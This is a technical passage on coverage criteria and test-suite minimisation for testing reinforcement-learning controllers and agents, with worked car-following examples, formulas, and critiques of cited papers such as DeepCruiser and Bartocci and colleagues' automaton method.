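A tester can start with coarse cells and split them selectively instead of choosing one cell size for the whole state space. For each cell, the tester records the concrete states that fell into it and what happened after each one. If some led to a failure and others did not, the tester looks for a boundary that separates them, splits the cell in two along it, and recomputes the transitions.

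In the car-following example, suppose a third test reaches cell F with the six-metre gap and crashes. A boundary at a closing speed of 6.5 metres per second splits F into a mild cell F1 and a severe cell F2. The transition D→F becomes D→F1 and D→F2, and F→E becomes F1→E. The number of observed transitions grows from eight to nine, and the coverage of the original two tests drops from 100% to 89%. Splitting also adds candidate test requirements that may be infeasible, such as the transitions from F2 to F1 and from F2 to E.

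It works better to label outcomes narrowly, for example by whether a collision follows within two seconds, or by a robustness value for each state like the one in *Mosaic*. The crashing car may have passed through A, B and D on its way to F, and other cars passed through the same cells safely. If every cell on a failing path counts as mixed, the procedure will split cells far from the collision.

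*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) refines boxes in this way to steer a controller away from unsafe states during training. When a concrete state proves unsafe, the method encloses it in a small box and splits the larger box around it. The abstraction may overestimate the unsafe regions found so far but must not underestimate them. According to the paper, repeated splitting can fragment the state space until the model is too large to handle. Cutting a small box out of the middle of a larger one leaves up to two further boxes per variable, so in Cart-Pole, which has four variables, a single unsafe state can turn one box into nine.

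Sometimes no boundary exists. If two cars with the same gap and closing speed fare differently because one has worn tyres, no cut on gap or speed will separate them, and a tester who keeps splitting cells will end up with one per episode. The tester can instead add tyre wear to the state variables, if the simulator exposes it, or accept a cell from which the car crashes with some probability.

Refinement also requires a test failure. The original two tests both pass, so there is no mixed outcome and the procedure does not split F.

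## Coverage criteria over abstract states and transitions

Once the cells are fixed, the tester has to decide what the tests should cover. The simplest criterion has one test requirement per cell, but a tester can also require coverage of the transitions between cells, the actions the controller takes in each cell, or the stages of a safety requirement. The same tests can have high coverage under one criterion and low coverage under another.

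### Lists drawn from training runs

In DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues list what the network did on its training data. Let $\hat S_M$ be the set of cells that the training runs visited and $\hat S_T$ the set that the tests visit. *Basic state coverage* is the share of the training cells that the tests reach:

$$\mathrm{BSCov} = \frac{|\hat S_T \cap \hat S_M|}{|\hat S_M|}$$

In the car-following example, suppose the training runs visited A, B, C, D and E and took transitions 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. During training, the car was never near the vehicle in front and closing fast (cell F), so the list excludes F and the transitions into and out of it. T1 visits A, B, C and D and scores 4 of 5. T2 also visits four cells, but one of them is F, so it scores 3 of 5.

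DeepStellar adds *weighted state coverage*. A general form of the idea replaces the count of cells with a sum of weights $w$:

$$\mathrm{WSCov} = \frac{\sum_{\hat s \in \hat S_T \cap \hat S_M} w(\hat s)}{\sum_{\hat s \in \hat S_M} w(\hat s)}$$

The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose 1,000 recorded training steps include 500 in A, 300 in C, 150 in E, 30 in B and 20 in D. A test that stays in A has a basic state coverage of 20%. If each cell's weight is its number of training steps, the same test scores 50%, and if the weight is one divided by that number, it scores 2%. *DeepCover* describes the purpose of DeepStellar's criterion as covering rarely visited states, which calls for the inverse weights. Neither weighting helps with F, which has no training steps.

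Du and colleagues also want tests to enter cells that training missed, because defects may show up in behaviour the network never trained on. They first define a distance between two cells:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\hat s, \hat s') = \sum_{j} |I_j(\hat s) - I_j(\hat s')|$$

Here $I_j$ is the cell's interval number along axis $j$. Let $B_k$ be the set of unvisited cells that are at most $k$ steps from the nearest visited one. The *k-step state boundary coverage* is then

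$$k\text{-SBCov} = \frac{|\hat S_T \cap B_k|}{|B_k|}$$

For the car, F differs from D by one interval of the gap and from E by one interval of the closing speed. It is therefore one step from the training cells, and $B_1$ contains only F. The 1-step boundary coverage is 0% for T1 and 100% for T2 and T3.

This list grows quickly on a larger grid. In three dimensions, a single visited cell has 6 neighbours one step away, 24 within two steps and 62 within three. DeepCruiser's finest grid has 736,894 unvisited cells, many of them possibly infeasible, so a low boundary score is hard to interpret. But a test that enters a boundary cell is valuable because it shows how the controller behaves in a situation it did not encounter in training.

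*Basic transition coverage* applies the first formula to steps between cells. With $\hat\delta_M$ for the transitions in the training runs and $\hat\delta_T$ for those in the tests, it is

$$\mathrm{BTCov} = \frac{|\hat\delta_T \cap \hat\delta_M|}{|\hat\delta_M|}$$

The table gives all three unweighted scores. Its last row combines T1 with a new test that starts in C, moves to E and returns to C.

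| Suite | Basic state | 1-step boundary | Basic transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 6 |
| T2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| T3 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 6 |
| T1 and T2 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 6 of 6 |
| T1 and C E C | 5 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 6 of 6 |

The last suite has full state and transition coverage, yet the car never enters F. A tester who relies on a list from training should therefore use a boundary criterion as well, or add by hand any dangerous cells that training missed.

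### Covering what the surroundings do

A transition depends partly on what happens around the car. DeepCruiser keeps separate probabilities for each group of inputs, which allows two further criteria. For each cell $\hat s$, let $\hat X_M(\hat s)$ be the groups of inputs that the network received there in training, and $\hat X_T(\hat s)$ those it receives there in the tests. *Input space coverage* is

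$$\mathrm{ISCov} = \frac{\sum_{\hat s \in \hat S_T \cap \hat S_M} |\hat X_T(\hat s)|}{\sum_{\hat s \in \hat S_M} |\hat X_M(\hat s)|}$$

As printed, this ratio can exceed 100% because the numerator includes inputs that the network never received in that cell during training. Counting only inputs that occur in both sets would fix this.

Take cell C, where the gap is medium and the car is closing slowly, and suppose the vehicle in front either holds its speed or brakes. In training, the car always moved to A when that vehicle held its speed. When it braked, the car moved to E three times out of four and to A once. Now compare two small suites:

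- In one suite, the vehicle in front holds its speed once and brakes once, and the car moves to A both times. This covers both inputs but only one of the two transitions out of C.
- In the other, the vehicle in front brakes twice, and the car moves once to A and once to E. This covers both transitions but only one input.

Input coverage and transition coverage therefore don't imply each other. *Weighted input coverage* combines the two. For each input that occurs in both training and the tests, it adds up the training probabilities of the destinations that the tests reached from that cell:

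$$\mathrm{WICov} = \frac{\sum_{\hat s \in \hat S_T \cap \hat S_M} \; \sum_{\hat x \in \hat X_T(\hat s) \cap \hat X_M(\hat s)} \; \sum_{\hat s' \in \hat\delta_T(\hat s)} \Pr_{\hat x}(\hat s, \hat s')}{\sum_{\hat s \in \hat S_M} |\hat X_M(\hat s)|}$$

The set $\hat\delta_T(\hat s)$ contains the cells that the tests reached directly from $\hat s$. For cell C alone, the suite with both inputs scores $(1 + 1/4)/2$, or 62.5%, and the suite with both transitions scores $(1/4 + 3/4)/2$, or 50%. Full coverage requires every input and every transition, so Du and colleagues call this criterion stronger than the other two.

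These weights are wrong for safety testing because they count rare transitions least. If one of the destinations after braking had a training probability of one in a thousand, a suite that missed it would lose only 0.05 percentage points of the score for cell C, although that destination may be the dangerous one. DeepCruiser also provides no experimental evidence for this criterion, since it evaluates only basic state coverage and leaves the other four criteria to future work.

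### Why transitions include states

A suite that takes every listed transition also visits every cell at either end of one, because a car can't move from D to F without visiting both. Transition coverage therefore *subsumes* state coverage for cells that lie on a transition.

A cell with no transitions is an exception. If the tester ignores steps within a cell, and the only training run to visit A stayed there throughout, A would be on the list of cells but would have no transitions. Du and colleagues count steps within a cell as transitions, which removes the exception for any run with at least two recorded states.

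Covering every state does not guarantee covering every transition. T3 visits all six cells but takes only five of the eight possible transitions. It never goes from D to C, from C to A or from C to E. A tester who stopped at full state coverage would not see the car recover from closing fast at a medium gap.

Subsumption also applies only to full coverage. Suppose one suite contains T2 and a short test from D to C, and another contains only T3, stopped when it reaches E. The first suite takes five transitions and visits four cells, while the second takes four transitions and visits five cells. The first therefore has higher transition coverage but lower state coverage.

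Nor does the stronger criterion necessarily find more failures: T1 and T2 take all eight transitions and still miss the crash in F.

A stricter list could include pairs of consecutive transitions. The car-following graph has eleven such pairs, counted by multiplying the number of arrows into each cell by the number out of it and adding the results. T1 and T2 exercise six, and T3 adds one more. One of the four missing pairs is E→C→A, the path that appears in the graph although no recorded car has followed it. Listing it prompts the tester to try it, but it may be infeasible. Requiring longer sequences would lengthen the list and increase the risk of including infeasible ones.

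### Criteria made for reinforcement learning

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* reviews 89 papers, but its table of coverage criteria has only two entries for reinforcement learning: a study of neuron coverage and *Multi-granularity coverage criteria for deep reinforcement learning systems* by Shi, Yin and Zheng (2024). The latter defines six criteria based on the ranges of states and actions seen during training. Using ranges requires less information than listing every visited cell, but ranges also include combinations that training never produced.

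*State boundary coverage* measures whether tests reach the edges of these ranges. With $d$ state variables, there are $2d$ ends to reach, so one formula that fits the survey's description is

$$\mathrm{StateBoundary} = \frac{\text{number of range ends that the tests reach or pass}}{2d}$$

If the gap in training ran from 3 to 40 metres and the closing speed from −5 to 10 metres per second, the two ranges have four endpoints. To measure coverage within the ranges, *K-multisection state coverage* divides the state space into equal sections and calculates the share that the tests reach.

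*Optimized state coverage* deals with combinations of variables. The tester chooses how many variables to combine, and the list contains every combination of their intervals. With $d$ variables, $m$ intervals each and combinations of $t$ variables, the number of requirements is

$$\binom{d}{t} m^t$$

With ten intervals per variable, Cart-Pole and the five-vehicle highway simulator from the previous section give these lists:

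| Variables combined | Cart-Pole (4 variables) | Highway (20 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 200 |
| 2 | 600 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,140,000 |
| All | 10,000 | $10^{20}$ |

A test suite can feasibly cover 19,000 pairs, but not $10^{20}$ cells. Each highway state contains 190 pairs, so a single test covers many at once. The k-projection coverage in the next section uses the same idea.

The drawback is that a dangerous combination may be missing from the list. The car-following example has five single values: far, mid, near, slow and fast. T1 and the test C E C cover all five, although the car is never near and closing fast at the same time. A list of pairs would include that combination, but pairs are no longer enough if the tester adds wet and dry roads. A suite could cover near with fast on a dry road, near with wet at a slow closing speed, and fast with wet at a medium gap, without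 testing near, fast and wet together.

*Action boundary coverage* and *K-multisection action coverage* apply the same calculations to the controller's outputs. For a car that accelerated at up to 2 metres per second squared in training and braked at up to 5, the tests must produce both extremes and a range of actions in between. The harder braking that would have prevented the crash in F is outside the training range, so full action coverage can't reveal that it is missing.

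*State-action coverage*, the share of possible state-action pairs that the tests produce, can have a maximum well below 100%. A deterministic controller takes only one action in each concrete state. If the cells are small enough that the controller takes the same action throughout each one, the highest possible score is one divided by the number of actions. On Cart-Pole, where the controller can only push left or right, the maximum is then 50%. A tester who doesn't know this may spend a long time looking for pairs the controller will never produce.

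### Turning the safety requirement into a list

The list can also come from an automaton built from the safety requirement itself. Bartocci and colleagues build theirs from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold within given times.

The example system has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which the tester sets, and two outputs, $c = 2a + b$ and $d = a + 10 - b$. The requirement applies whenever $a$ is at least 4 at two consecutive time steps. If $b$ is zero or negative at the second step, $c$ must be at least 4 at that step or the next. If $b$ is positive at the second step, $d$ must be at least 6 at that step or the next.

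The automaton starts in location $s_0$. The table shows both tests step by step.

| Test | Step | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Transition | New location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 11 | $t_0$ | $s_0$ |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 12 | $t_1$ | $s_1$ |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 11 | $t_2$ | $s_0$ |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 12 | $t_1$ | $s_1$ |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −8 | 0 | 22 | $t_7$ | $s_2$ |
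| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | $t_{11}$ | $s_0$ |

In Test 1, $a$ reaches 4 only once, so the requirement never applies. In Test 2, it applies at the second step. Since $b$ is negative and $c$ is 0, the system has one more step to bring $c$ to 4, and it does. Together, the tests visit $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ and take five different transitions, counting $t_1$ once, which accounts for the 60% location coverage and 36% transition coverage.

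The missing coverage matters because neither test triggers the requirement with a positive $b$, so the rule about $d$ remains untested. If the tester holds $a$ at 4 and $b$ at 9 for three steps, $d$ stays at 5 and the system breaks the rule. The paper's counterexample has $a$ at 4 and $b$ above 2, but with these equations $b$ has to be above 8. Test 2 was also one step away from a failure. If $a$ had stayed at 4 and $b$ at −8, $c$ would have been 0 again at the third step, which is too late to satisfy the rule.

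The same method works for the car. Suppose the requirement is that a car that enters F must have left it by the third reading. The automaton then needs four locations: $q_0$ for a car outside F, $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the first and second readings in F, and $q_3$ for a violation. It has seven transitions:

- $q_0 \to q_0$ and $q_0 \to q_1$
- $q_1 \to q_0$ and $q_1 \to q_2$
- $q_2 \to q_0$ and $q_2 \to q_3$
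- $q_3 \to q_3$, because a violation is permanent

T1 passes vacuously because it never enters F, and its low coverage of one location and one transition makes this visible. If T2 leaves F after one reading, it covers two locations and three transitions. To cover $q_1 \to q_2$, the tester needs a car that stays in F longer, which the grid criteria do not require. However, the automaton does not record how small the gap is, so it is no better than the grid at distinguishing mild cases from severe ones.

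A controller that always meets the requirement can never reach $q_3$, so it can cover at most three of the four locations and five of the seven transitions. To make full coverage possible without a failure, the tester can exclude the violation from the list of items to cover and still check for it with the oracle.

### What to divide by

Each of these criteria is a fraction, and the tester has some freedom in choosing its denominator. For abstract transitions, the denominator can count those seen in training, those the car can make, or all ordered pairs of different cells. The table compares these three choices for the car.

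| Suite | Seen in training (6) | Feasible (8) | All ordered pairs (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 67% | 50% | 13% |
| T2 | 33% | 50% | 13% |
| T3 | 50% | 63% | 17% |
| T1 and T2 | 100% | 100% | 27% |

The choice of list can also change which suite scores higher. T1 scores higher than T3 on the training list but lower on the other two. The training list omits D→F and F→E from both the numerator and the denominator, so T3 gets no credit for taking the car through the most dangerous cell.

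A tester would usually prefer the feasible list but has no way of knowing it. For a real controller, the tester needs a run that makes a transition to show that it is possible, and a proof to show that it is impossible. The other two lists can give bounds on feasible coverage. On DeepCruiser's finest grid, the 100 recordings reached 5.5% of the cells in the training list, which is about 1.4% of all cells in the grid. If the recordings visited no cells outside the training list, their coverage of feasible cells must lie between these two figures. That range is too wide to give a good estimate of how much testing remains.

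Bartocci and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the tester chooses inputs and the system chooses outputs. The tester can reach some locations whatever the system does, can reach others only if the system happens to choose outputs that lead there, and cannot reach the rest. The tester can drop the unreachable locations from the list of those to cover but should keep the ones that depend on the system's outputs, although the tester may never find out whether the controller can reach them.

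Retraining also causes a problem for lists from training, because the new controller visits different cells and the list changes. Scores of 90% before and after retraining may refer to different sets of requirements, and the same tests can score lower simply because the new controller explored more during training. A tester comparing two versions should measure both against the same list.

For the language-model agents that *AgentAssay* covers, whose possible conversations have no natural total, state coverage is

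$$C_{\text{state}} = 1 - e^{-n/\lambda}$$

where $n$ is the number of distinct abstract states that the tests reached and $\lambda$ is the number the tester expects for that kind of agent. If the tests reach exactly as many states as expected, the score is 63%. Twice as many give 86% and three times as many give 95%. An agent with exactly $\lambda$ abstract states could therefore never score above 63%, even if the tests reached all of them. The score also depends on the tester's estimate: with 50 states reached, raising $\lambda$ from 50 to 100 lowers it from 63% to 39%.

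For an agent's decision paths, meaning its sequences of actions and tool calls, *AgentAssay* estimates the total from the tests themselves. It uses the Chao1 formula, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area, including those they have not yet seen:

$$\text{estimated total} = D + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

$D$ is the number of distinct paths observed, $f_1$ the number observed exactly once and $f_2$ the number observed exactly twice. Many paths observed only once suggest that many others remain unseen. A tester could use the same formula for abstract transitions. If the tests have covered 40 transitions, 10 of them once and 5 twice, the estimated total is 50 and coverage is 80%. If another test adds one new transition, the estimate rises to 53.1 and coverage falls to 77%, although the suite has become more thorough. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that its path coverage can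 fall in this way. The formula also assumes random sampling, so it is unsuitable when the tester picks tests because they reach new transitions.

Another solution is to report only a count, without a denominator. The survey lists several criteria of this kind, such as the number of different activation patterns in a network. A count is enough to compare two suites on the same controller with the same cells, but not to determine how much remains untested.

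### Counting only failing episodes

Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, use "coverage" for a measure of failures. Their tool tests teams of learned controllers for unfairness, which they define as an episode in which the team members' rewards are too unequal. They divide the team's joint state space into $N$ cells and calculate

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{N} \left| \bigcup_{e \in \mathcal F} C(e) \right|$$

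where $\mathcal F$ is the set of failing episodes and $C(e)$ is the set of cells that episode $e$ visits. The purpose is to distinguish a thousand near-identical failures from failures spread across many situations. A passing episode adds nothing. T1, T2 and T3 all pass, so together they have a failure coverage of 0% even though they visit every cell.

The measure also includes every cell on the way to a failure. If a car passes through cells A, B and D and crashes in F, its failure coverage is four of the six cells, although nothing went wrong in the first three. A single failure at the end of a long episode can therefore look like several different failures.

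Wang and Xie compared FairTest with four other methods on three tasks, each with two training algorithms. FairTest found the most failures in all six combinations, but GMT, which generates unfamiliar initial states, had higher failure coverage in three. On a navigation task, for example, GMT's 736 failures covered 53% of the cells, while FairTest's 1,055 covered 44%. Wang and Xie attribute GMT's wider coverage to scattered exploration and conclude that it does not mean GMT is more effective. That is reasonable if the goal is to find as many failures as possible, but they introduced failure coverage to assess diversity, and by that measure GMT did better in those three combinations.

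### Neurons instead of situations

*Neuron coverage* treats each neuron in the network as a test requirement, without using cells. A test covers a neuron if it makes the neuron's output exceed a set threshold. The survey credits the idea to DeepXplore, a 2017 paper that compared neurons to statements in an ordinary program.

Neuron coverage has a weakness for controllers: a test can reach 100% without entering every abstract state. Suppose a network has two neurons, one active whenever the gap is mid or near and the other whenever the car is closing fast. Both are active in cell D, so T1 reaches 100% neuron coverage without entering F. The controller's behavior in F depends on how strongly each neuron responds and how the network combines the responses, but neuron coverage records only whether each neuron was active.

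In 2020, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, applied the measure to two networks trained on Mountain Car. They defined four versions. For step $i$ of episode $e$, basic neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(i,e) = \frac{\text{number of neurons active at step } i \text{ of episode } e}{\text{number of neurons in the network}}$$

A cumulative version counts every neuron that has been active at least once so far. The other two versions apply the same formulas to a single layer.

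Trujillo and colleagues trained each network five times, for 1,000 episodes of at most 200 steps. After each training episode in which the car reached the top of the hill, they ran 20 test episodes. Cumulative coverage during training averaged 95% for Model A and 86% for Model B, but Model A reached the top in only 42% of its test episodes, compared with 77% for Model B. The correlation between basic neuron coverage and reward was −0.06 for Model A and −0.56 for Model B. They conclude that good neuron coverage does not necessarily mean success in the task.

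This is evidence against using neuron coverage to judge how well a controller has learned, though it comes from only one simple task. It doesn't settle whether neuron coverage is useful for choosing tests. Testers look for episodes in which the controller fails, and those usually earn low rewards, so if episodes with high neuron coverage tend to have low rewards, they may be good candidates for testing. Checking this would require comparing the number of failures found by high-coverage and low-coverage suites of the same size, but Trujillo and colleagues measured only reward.

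In some training runs, every neuron in Model A was active at some point. Once a test suite has activated every neuron, neuron coverage gives no reason to add another test, even if many driving situations remain untried. The survey describes stricter criteria for controllers in FalsifAI, a 2023 tool. One requires a neuron to stay active for a given length of time, which makes full coverage harder to reach. But an inactive neuron is still less helpful to a tester than an empty cell, because only the cell describes a situation to set up. Cell F, for example, describes a car that is near and closing fast.

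## Choosing the smallest suite that keeps the coverage

After running a pool of tests, the tester can record the results in a table with one row per requirement, one column per test, and a mark wherever a test exercises a requirement. The smallest suite with the same coverage is the smallest set of columns that has at least one mark in every row. This is the *set cover* problem, which *Understanding Set Cover* (2012) describes as one of Karp's original 21 NP-complete problems.

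### Two integer programs

Let $P$ be the pool of tests. Each test $\tau$ gets a variable $x_\tau$, which is 1 if the tester keeps the test and 0 otherwise. The set-cover program is

$$\min \sum_{\tau \in P} x_\tau \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\tau:\, r \in R(\tau,C)} x_\tau \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } r \in C, \qquad x_\tau \in \{0,1\}$$

For each requirement, one constraint ensures that at least one selected test exercises it. The list $C$ can only contain requirements that some test in the pool exercises, since otherwise no choice of tests would satisfy all the constraints.

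In the car-following example, only T1 takes transitions 3 and 4, so their constraints reduce to $x_1 \ge 1$. Only T2 takes transition 8, so $x_2 \ge 1$. These two tests satisfy the other constraints, so the solver sets $x_3$ to 0.

With a fixed budget of $b$ tests, the problem becomes *maximum coverage*. It needs a second variable $y_r$ for each requirement, which can be 1 only if the suite exercises $r$:

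$$\max \sum_{r \in C} y_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_r \le \sum_{\tau:\, r \in R(\tau,C)} x_\tau, \qquad \sum_{\tau \in P} x_\tau \le b, \qquad x_\tau, y_r \in \{0,1\}$$

A pool of 40 tests has about a trillion subsets. Solvers avoid checking them all by ruling out large groups at once, and the tester can shrink the table beforehand. If only one test exercises some requirement, the suite must include that test. If everything one test covers is also covered by another, the tester can drop the first. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) calls exact solutions infeasible for realistic programs but also notes that recent solvers can find them. These statements are compatible because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real tables are easier. *SeqTG* (2026), which generates tests for combinations of settings, solves the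 set-cover program as its last step to discard unnecessary tests.

### The greedy rule

The usual alternative to an exact solver is greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the test that exercises the most requirements not yet covered. On the running example it goes like this:

| Pick | New from T1 | New from T2 | New from T3 | Choice | Transitions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | T3 | 5 of 8 |
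| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | T1 | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | – | 1 | – | T2 | 8 of 8 |

The greedy algorithm picks T3 first because T3 covers the most on its own. It never removes a test it has picked, so it ends with all three tests, although T1 and T2 alone would be enough.

How far can it fall short? Take the fixed budget first. Suppose the best $b$ tests cover $M$ requirements and greedy has covered $g$ so far. The best $b$ tests together cover at least $M - g$ requirements that greedy still lacks, so at least one of them covers $(M-g)/b$ or more. Greedy's next pick adds at least as many. Each pick therefore cuts the shortfall to at most $1 - 1/b$ of its previous size, and after $b$ picks

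$$g \ \ge\ \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{b}\right)^b\right) M \ \ge\ \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) M \ \approx\ 0.63\,M$$

With two picks the bound is 75%, or six of the eight transitions. In the example, greedy covers seven.

The same argument works for full coverage. If the smallest suite has $k^*$ tests, fewer than $|C|\,e^{-j/k^*}$ requirements remain after $j$ picks. Once $j$ reaches $k^* \ln |C|$, fewer than one requirement remains, so all are covered. *Understanding Set Cover* reports a slightly different bound from Johnson, which is the minimum times the harmonic number $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, where $n = |C|$. For 1,000 requirements, $H_n$ is about 7.5, so greedy could select up to 74 tests where ten suffice. For the eight transitions, the bound is five tests, which is uninformative because the pool has only three.

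A fast algorithm with much better guarantees is unlikely to exist. Feige's *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* gives matching hardness results for both problems. For maximum coverage, beating $1 - 1/e$ by any fixed margin is NP-hard. His result for set cover needed a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms. Dinur and Steurer's *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) removed that assumption by proving that approximating set cover within $(1-\varepsilon)\ln n$ is NP-hard for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

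Feige also describes hard cases in which every test exercises the same number of requirements and every requirement occurs in the same number of tests. If the budget is just large enough for non-overlapping tests to cover everything, randomly chosen tests cover about 63% of the requirements on average, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more. Footprints from a controller are rarely this uniform. A few tests usually exercise rare transitions, and these tests are easy to identify.

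A tester can also check how good a particular result is. The largest footprint in the example has five transitions, so covering eight takes at least two tests, and a suite of two is as small as possible. On larger tables, it makes sense to run both greedy selection and an exact solver and compare their results, as *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (2026) does when choosing among rules that relate a program's outputs on different inputs. The paper merges identical columns first, because otherwise the two methods can appear to disagree when they have only picked different copies of the same column.

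### Minimal and minimum suites

After the greedy selection, the tester goes through the selected tests and removes any whose requirements the remaining tests together cover. T1 and T2 together cover every transition in T3, so the tester removes T3. T1 and T2 must stay because only T1 covers transitions 3 and 4, and only T2 covers transition 8.

The pass guarantees a *minimal* suite, one from which no test can be removed without losing coverage. A *minimum* suite has the fewest tests of any suite with the same coverage. Every minimum suite is minimal, but a minimal suite may not be minimum. For example, if the requirements are the six abstract states instead of the transitions, the suite of T1 and T2 is minimal because removing T1 would lose A and B, and removing T2 would lose E and F. It isn't minimum, since T3 alone visits all six states. Papers don't always make this distinction. *On the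 Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* uses "minimal" for the smallest suite.

Removing redundant tests doesn't always reduce a greedy selection to the smallest suite. Suppose a system has 14 transitions, and two tests cover seven each with no overlap. Three other tests cover eight, four and two transitions, also without overlap, and each shares half of its transitions with each of the first two tests. Greedy selection picks the test that covers eight. Each of the first two tests would now add only three new transitions, so it picks the test that covers four, and then the one that covers two. It ends with three tests, none of them redundant, although the first two would cover every transition. In a larger example of the same design, with 1,022 transitions, greedy selection picks nine tests when two still suffice.

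The order of removal can also matter, because dropping one redundant test may make another necessary. *New Greedy Heuristics For Set Cover and Set Packing* (2013) points out that choosing which tests to drop is itself a set-cover problem, and suggests running the greedy algorithm again on only the selected tests. The second run changes nothing in the running example, because the selected tests are the whole pool.

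### Covering combinations of conditions

For some criteria, the tester can work out a test's footprint without running anything. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) describe each test by $n$ conditions, such as the weather or the number of lanes, each with a few possible values. Their *k-projection coverage* lists the possible combinations of values for every choice of $k$ conditions, like optimized state coverage in the previous section, but also specifies how many tests each combination needs.

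The tester assigns a whole-number weight to each value, and the required number of tests for a combination is normally the product of its weights. If rain and a curved road each have weight 3, the suite needs nine tests with rain on a curved road. Let $\Delta$ be a choice of $k$ conditions and $v$ a possible combination of their values. With $N_\Delta(v)$ for the number of tests that contain the combination and $W_\Delta(v)$ for the number required, the coverage is

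$$\mathrm{cov}^k = \frac{\sum_{\Delta} \sum_{v} \min\left(N_\Delta(v),\, W_\Delta(v)\right)}{\sum_{\Delta} \sum_{v} W_\Delta(v)}$$

Because of the minimum, extra tests of one combination cannot make up for too few of another. In one of the paper's examples, six data points with three conditions and weights of 2 reach 83% coverage (15/18) for $k = 1$, but only 17% (18/108) for $k = 2$.

The next table shows how the list grows for 20 conditions with three values each and all weights equal to 1. The last column is a lower bound, because $k$ conditions have $3^k$ combinations of values and each test can contain only one of them.

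| $k$ | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 9 |
| 3 | 30,780 | 27 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 3,486,784,401 |

The paper prints 10,260 for $k = 3$, but 1,140 triples with 27 combinations each make 30,780. In general, if each condition has at most $m$ values and each weight is at most $\beta$, then $\binom{n}{k} m^k \beta^k$ tests are always enough. For a fixed $k$, this bound grows only polynomially with the number of conditions.

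Computing the coverage is easy for a fixed $k$ if any value can occur with any other. Rules that forbid some combinations make it harder, because the tester has to work out which combinations are allowed, but the problem is still in NP. Finding the fewest additional tests is easy for $k = 1$, because each new test can fill one gap in every condition that still has one. The number of tests needed is therefore the number of gaps in the condition that has the most.

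For $k = 3$, Cheng and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether one more test can raise the coverage to a given level. They translate a logic puzzle with yes/no variables into a testing problem. Each clause becomes an existing test containing the three values that would make the clause false. A new test gains the maximum number of triples only if it repeats none of these triples, and then its values solve the puzzle. They also state in the introduction that finding the minimum suite for $k = 3$ is NP-complete, but their proof covers only the choice of one test.

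They therefore use a 0-1 program to find the single test that adds the most coverage. It has a variable $z_{i,j}$ for each condition $i$ and value $j$, with exactly one value per condition set to 1. For each combination that still needs tests, a further variable $o$ records whether the new test contains it, through the constraint

$$0 \ \le\ \sum_{i \in \Delta} z_{i,v_i} - k\,o \ \le\ k - 1$$

If the new test has all $k$ values, the sum is $k$, and the right-hand inequality forces $o = 1$. If any value is missing, the sum is at most $k - 1$, and the left-hand inequality forces $o = 0$. The program maximises the sum of the $o$ variables. Rules such as "no second lane on a one-lane road" are added as constraints.

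Repeating this until nothing is missing is again greedy selection, but from all possible combinations instead of a recorded pool. Cheng and colleagues tried it on images for a neural network that detects cars ahead, with three kinds of weather and five two-valued conditions. They started with five existing images and generated six more to complete the coverage of pairs. The resulting eleven images are far fewer than the 72 full combinations that the rule about lanes allows. A smaller suite may be possible, although any suite needs at least six images, one for each pair of weather and road shape.

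### A minimum scenario set for evasive manoeuvres

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, define a minimum suite that has to satisfy several criteria at once. The function under test swerves or drifts around an obstacle when braking alone would be too late. They divide the test conditions, such as speed and road friction, into cells, and call a scenario set *minimum* if no smaller one satisfies four constraints:

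- Cell coverage (C1): every listed cell has at least $n_c$ tests.
- Boundary coverage (C2): for every continuous condition, tests include the lower and upper edges of each interval where feasible.
- Combination coverage (C3): the tests include every allowed combination of two or three influential conditions, as in k-projection coverage with weights of 1.
- Malfunction coverage (C4): every way in which the function can go wrong, such as manoeuvring too late, has at least $n_m$ tests from the conditions where it is a hazard.

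The optimisation also demands a sufficiently precise estimate of the success rate in every cell. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, the paper sets

$$n_c \ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

Keeping the error within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 185 independent tests per cell. The formula guarantees this only for each cell separately, although the paper states that it holds for all cells at once. Bounding the error in all cells at once requires dividing $\delta$ by the number of cells, which raises the number of tests per cell to 538 for the 1,165 cells of the paper's finest grid.

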